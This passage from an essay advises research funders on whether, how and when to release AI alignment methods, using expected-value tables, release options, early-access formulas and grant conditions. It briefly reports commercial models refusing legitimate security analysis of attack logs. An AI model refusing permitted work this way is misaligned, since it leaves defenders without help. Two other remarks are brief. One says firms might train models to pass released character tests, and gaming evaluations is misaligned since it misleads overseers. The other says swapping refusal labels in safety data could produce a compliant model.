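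The character-training estimate has the same weakness. If the funder assumes that open developers' c could be anywhere from 3 to 7, with every value equally likely, the total is positive in 77% of cases. With a range of 2 to 12, it is positive in 41%. Both percentages mostly reflect the choice of range, so neither is a reliable estimate of the chance that the release would do good.

The funder can allow for a rough estimate by moving it towards what experience suggests. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) explains the adjustment by comparing a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. When the errors follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

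(e / σₑ² + m / σₘ²) / (1 / σₑ² + 1 / σₘ²)

where e is the estimate, m is the value that experience suggests, and σₑ and σₘ are the standard deviations that express how uncertain each one is.

Suppose experience suggests that similar releases are worth zero on average before subtracting the grant, with a standard deviation of 2 units, and the estimate of 4.16 units has an error of 6 units. That average then gets nine times as much weight as the estimate, and the adjusted total is about 0.4 units, or $17,000. If the error were only 2 units, the adjusted total would be 2.1 units, or $83,000, which is still less than the $100,000 grant.

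m and σₘ are hard to choose because nobody has measured the value of many past alignment releases. GiveWell acknowledges a similar problem for charities, where it isn't clear which other programs to compare with, and thinks a formula alone can rarely make such adjustments well. But a funder who leaves the adjustment out is treating a total built from 25 guesses as if it were a measurement.

The adjustment matters even more when a funder chooses among proposals, because the funder has probably overestimated the value of the one with the highest estimate. Šimčikas (2019), in *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading*, compares this to weighing ten identical objects on inaccurate scales, where the object that seems heaviest is the one with the largest upward error.

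### The case for not quantifying at all

A funder could reasonably refuse to make a table like this. The sign of the total depends on s and c, which depend on how dangerous AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because there are no similar past events to count and no theory to calculate it from. They add that forecasters can't prove their skill either, because checking predictions about very rare events would take an impossibly large number of forecasts.

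In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters put it close to zero. These estimates differ by at least a factor of 100. Even a twofold error in c would reverse the character-training estimate.

A numerical estimate can also make a decision worse. A board that sees "+4.2" may forget that the figure came from guesses, and applicants may learn which guesses to dispute. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) warns that one missing or poorly estimated input can make a single chain of reasoning go badly wrong. For example, the table has no entry for labs that respond to the release by sharing less of their next method.

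The post recommends looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of the uncertain ones. For the character-training grant, the funder could ask whether researchers need the code, whether a strong competitor lacks it, whether similar releases have turned out well, and whether people with opposing views of AI risk would support it. If most answers were favorable, the funder would pay. This would take less time than the table, and one wild guess couldn't decide the outcome.

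This is a strong argument against deciding by the total alone, but a weaker one against calculating it. The funder still has to approve or reject the grant. If it does so without numbers, it relies on the same uncertain judgments but makes them harder to see. For instance, asking whether a strong competitor lacks the code is asking about p. With the table, two colleagues might find that they disagree only about c for open developers. They would then only need to agree on whether it is above or below 6.1.

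The follow-up checks described earlier can correct the funder's guesses about p, a and M. They reveal much less about s and c, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies much more strongly to those two inputs. The funder should use ranges and break-even values for them, and calculate the total under more than one view of AI risk.

The critics accept some uses of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on governments, which must justify restrictions to the people affected, and accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. A foundation is private, although its releases also affect people who had no say in them. GiveWell values explicit models for discussion and for finding ideas that intuition would miss. Open Philanthropy considers its estimates alongside benefits that are hard to quantify and the applicant's leadership and track record.

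A funder could likewise treat the total as one consideration, giving it more weight the further it is from zero. Here the total is 1.7 units (4.2 minus a cost of 2.5), so it should count for little. The funder would do better to pay for a short trial with several research teams before deciding, because the total is negative if fewer than about 30% of those who lack the method would use it.

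## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

The worked estimate compares publishing the whole character-training recipe with publishing nothing. A funder can also pay for a release that is partial, limited to certain users or delayed. These choices change a and M, so they can improve the total even if s and c remain in dispute.

### Forms of release

The table applies to the worked estimate Shevlane and Dafoe's pattern, in which insight helps the most capable groups, code helps less capable ones, and weights help those that can't pay for training. The values of a are illustrative guesses, and the third row is the original estimate.

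| Form of release | Frontier labs' a | Open developers' a | Small developers' a | Researchers' a | Misusers' a | Total before the grant's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Paper, code and instructions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 3.0 |
| The same with training data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| The same with data and trained weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
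| Code and data for vetted researchers only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Code and data for everyone after six months | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Releasing a paper without its code barely slows the large developers, which can write the code themselves. The net harm they account for falls only from 2.6 units to 2.2, while the researchers' contribution falls from 8.1 units to 2.7. Withholding code is therefore a poor way to limit spillover, but it limits misuse much better, at least for a while. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a paper often prompts further work that makes the idea easier to apply. OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment did so within months.

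Releasing code raises *a* for small developers, researchers and misusers. It affects *M* less for a team that could have written its own version from the paper, as Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 suggest.

Releasing training data helps people who can run the code but would struggle to write good examples, which Lambert found to be the hard part of character training. It also raises s for researchers, who can change part of the data and see the effect. The danger depends on the data. If a dataset pairs refusals of dangerous requests with compliant answers, anyone can swap the labels and train a model to comply. Swapping the labels in the open character-training data would mostly push a model back towards its ordinary manner.

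Trained weights matter little when training costs $10 per character. They could matter a lot for a very large model, but only to people who can run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the chips that run AI models, for its Kimi K3. Few tutoring firms could use a better-behaved version of such a large model. Weights also come with a set character, so a fraudster would gain little from a model trained to be honest. If the release included a deceptive persona for auditors to study, and this doubled the misusers' a to 0.2, the total would fall from 6.2 to 3.5.

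Giving access only to vetted researchers can keep some of the research benefit while excluding other users. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington published code for building Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. Other researchers had to email them to get the weights for the larger versions, which became public several months later. The table assumes that vetting admits half of the researchers who would have used an open release. If it admitted slightly more than half, restricted access would have a higher net value than open publication, before counting leaks and administrative costs.

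*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends this kind of access for models too risky to release openly. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a user who abuses it, but it can't take back a recipe that a researcher has read. The university group could get closer to hosted access by running a training service, where researchers would send in a constitution and receive a trained model. They could then compare many characters, but they couldn't inspect the method.

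Delaying publication leaves everyone with fewer months. Suppose the group waits six months and the 24-month horizon still ends on the same date. M falls from 13 to 8 for safety researchers, from 15 to 10 for small developers and misusers, from 8 to 4 for open developers, and from 3 to 0.4 for frontier labs. The total falls from 4.2 to 3.0, so the delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time, perhaps to fix a defect or finish a test for detecting misuse.

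Others may also end the delay early by reproducing the work. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model. By then, two master's students at Brown University had published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile.

A funder can combine the last two options. If half of the researchers got the code and data immediately and everyone else waited six months, the total would be 4.6. That is slightly higher than for immediate open release, but the difference is much smaller than the likely errors in the inputs.

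### When early access gives a head start

Commey calculates the chance that early access gives selected defenders a head start. They must put the capability to use before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which the selected users put the capability to use, λ is the rate at which others find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window. The first part is the chance that the selected users would finish first if the window never closed. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before it closes.

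In one of Commey's examples, μ is 0.5 a year and λ is 4 a year, so the selected users need two years on average and the others need three months. The window lasts one year. The first part is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the second is 98.9%, so the chance of success is about 11%. An endless window would raise it only to 11.1%. At the rates in Commey's main scenario (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), the chance of success with a one-year window is about 70%.

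To use the formula for a method, the funder has to decide what counts as success. For character training, success might mean that researchers find and document the method's main failures before open developers build it into their products. Suppose the researchers need six months on average, the open developers would otherwise wait nine months, and the window lasts six months. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

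| Change (all figures illustrative) | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Window of 12 months | 58% |
| Researchers need three months on average | 70% |
| Recipients may leak the method, after 12 months on average | 41% |

Paying for engineers and computing to speed up the researchers would help more than doubling the window. Commey's model leaves out leaks from selected users. Such leaks are a particular problem for methods because a conversation can be enough to pass on a method. The last row adds these leaks to λ.

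The formula is also too optimistic about short windows. With a constant rate, a project that takes six months on average has a 15% chance of finishing in its first month, which is too high for a careful study. But missing the deadline matters less for a method than for a software flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A study of how trained characters fail is still useful after companies have started using those characters. And if a company already has the method, the researchers can't get a head start on it.

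Commey recommends tying early access to concrete milestones, such as tested patches. For the character-training grant, early access could end when the researchers deliver their report or after six months, whichever comes first.

### Conditions for the grant agreement

Most of these choices have to go into the agreement, because the funder has much less influence once it has paid.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for research on AI and biosecurity, makes open-source licensing the default. Applicants who want to limit access because of possible harm must justify the restriction. They also need a procedure for handling security-sensitive findings, including unexpected ones. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that restrictions depend on the funding source and the project type, and that applicants should check with the funder before sharing results.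 This is more flexible, but a university group could spend a year on a method before learning that it can't publish it.

A better condition would name the reviewers in advance and let the grantee publish unless the reviewers object within, say, 30 days. A large funder can't examine every release closely. UK AISI, for example, announced 60 grantees in its first round, after more than 800 applications. It would make sense to reserve full reviews for methods that could improve a product or help people deceive others.

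The AI Safety Fund's criteria don't mention capability gains, so a funder would have to add a requirement to measure capability effects. The funding agreement could require the two-copy test described earlier and specify the benchmarks, who runs them and what difference in scores would trigger a review. That difference has to be larger than those that chance alone often produces.

**Staged release.** DSIT, the UK government's technology department, publishes the standard agreement for Alignment Project grants that it funds. Grantees own what they produce, and the department gets an irrevocable license to use and publish it in support of other projects. A similar license would help a funder whose grantee lost interest in publishing, but the funder would need a separate condition to stop a grantee from publishing too early.

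A funder may be able to put such a condition in the payment schedule. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, the standard agreement isn't negotiable, but it has a payment schedule and a list of performance measures that differ for each project. A funder using this format could make the tests the first milestone, early access the second and publication the third. Releasing the tests first would let firms check their chatbots' characters before the recipe came out, though some firms might then train their models to pass those tests.

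**Support for users.** A funder could offer the people who use the results the same help that some programs offer grantees. The AI company Thinking Machines offers grantees model access and support for up to six months, and UK AISI may provide computing credits and expert advice. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* also includes a selection criterion for how easy a method is to implement, reproduce and apply in different settings.

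Support has an advantage over publication because the funder can choose who gets it. A help desk for safety researchers would raise their a without helping fraudsters much. In the worked estimate, raising the researchers' a from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 1.35 units, or about $54,000, so a $20,000 support budget could easily pay for itself.

### What restriction costs

Restricting access reduces the number of users, and vetting may exclude people whose work would have been valuable. Two of the six known uses of the open character-training method were hobby projects. The people who made them might not have had an institution to vouch for them, or might not have bothered to apply.

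Restrictions can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. Commey describes how staff at Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026. They had more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions to analyze. The commercial models they tried first refused requests that contained real attack commands, so they finished the work using GLM-5.2 on their own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to give trusted users a copy they can run themselves.

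A method with fewer users also gets less scrutiny. Because outsiders could download and test the character-trained models, they discovered how much weaker the models' personas were in emails. Under vetted access, someone would first have had to approve that experiment, possibly one of the method's inventors.

Gatekeepers may favor people they know, even if they try to be fair, and may have interests of their own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, their joint industry body. The 2024 call described the fund as independent of its funders and open to their critics. But according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum has managed the fund directly since the first administrator announced its own closure in June 2025. If the character-training group applied there, an industry body would be deciding whether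 to fund an open version of a method that its members keep private.

Commey notes a similar problem when labs decide on their own releases. Controlled access brings a lab revenue and user data whether or not it makes anyone safer, so the lab may restrict access more than is good for society. A lab can also release too much if openness wins it customers and other people bear the harm.

A restriction can still be justified despite these drawbacks, because a funder can lift it later but can't recall a release. But a temporary restriction may become permanent if nobody has a reason to lift it. The agreement should therefore give each restriction an end date and require a new decision to extend it.

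### Keeping capabilities private and alignment public

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a general rule instead of case-by-case decisions. Developers would keep capability work private and publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and tests. The post is mainly about governments, which it expects to take over the development of the most powerful AI. It argues that if the United States published a better way to detect deceptive answers, it would keep its lead in capability while its rivals became less likely to lose control of their own systems.

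In the formula, this means assuming that c is close to zero for every group. The post explicitly claims that alignment methods don't help anyone win wars or build better products. The board member whose total for the worked estimate was 15.7 units made nearly the same assumption.

The post then concedes that RLHF improves both alignment and capability. For such mixed methods, it suggests removing the details that matter for capability, or accepting a small downside when that is impossible. Character training would be hard to edit this way because its effects on safety and product quality overlap so much. Removing the commercially useful details could make the release useless to researchers.

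The rule also assumes that rivals would use what they received. Some may already have adequate methods and choose not to apply them, as Z.ai may have done with GLM-5.2's safeguards. The post warns that authoritarian governments could replace human enforcers with machines, and a method that makes machines more obedient could help them do so.

The rule works much better for the methods that the post describes as almost purely about alignment, such as evaluation benchmarks, monitoring systems and tools for understanding what happens inside a model. A funder could publish these by default and save its detailed estimates for mixed methods, which would also leave gatekeepers with fewer decisions.

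### A checklist for the grant officer

1. List the parts that the applicants could release separately: paper, code, instructions, data, weights and tests.
2. Approve open publication of tests and monitoring tools unless someone identifies a specific danger. Use the remaining steps for everything else.
3. For each part, write down whose a or M it would change. Leave out parts that mainly help groups whose use would do more harm than good.
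4. Ask what share of the intended users would pass vetting. If it is small, compare open release with no release.
5. If selected users will get early access, name them and the work they must finish. Estimate μ and λ, and consider paying to speed up the work before lengthening the window.
6. Before the project starts, agree on the capability tests and the results that would trigger a review.
7. Name reviewers who don't compete with the applicants, and set a deadline for their decision.
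8. Give every restriction an end date. Record what would reopen the decision sooner, such as another group publishing a similar method.
9. Hold back the final payment until several intended users have run the release without the applicants' help.
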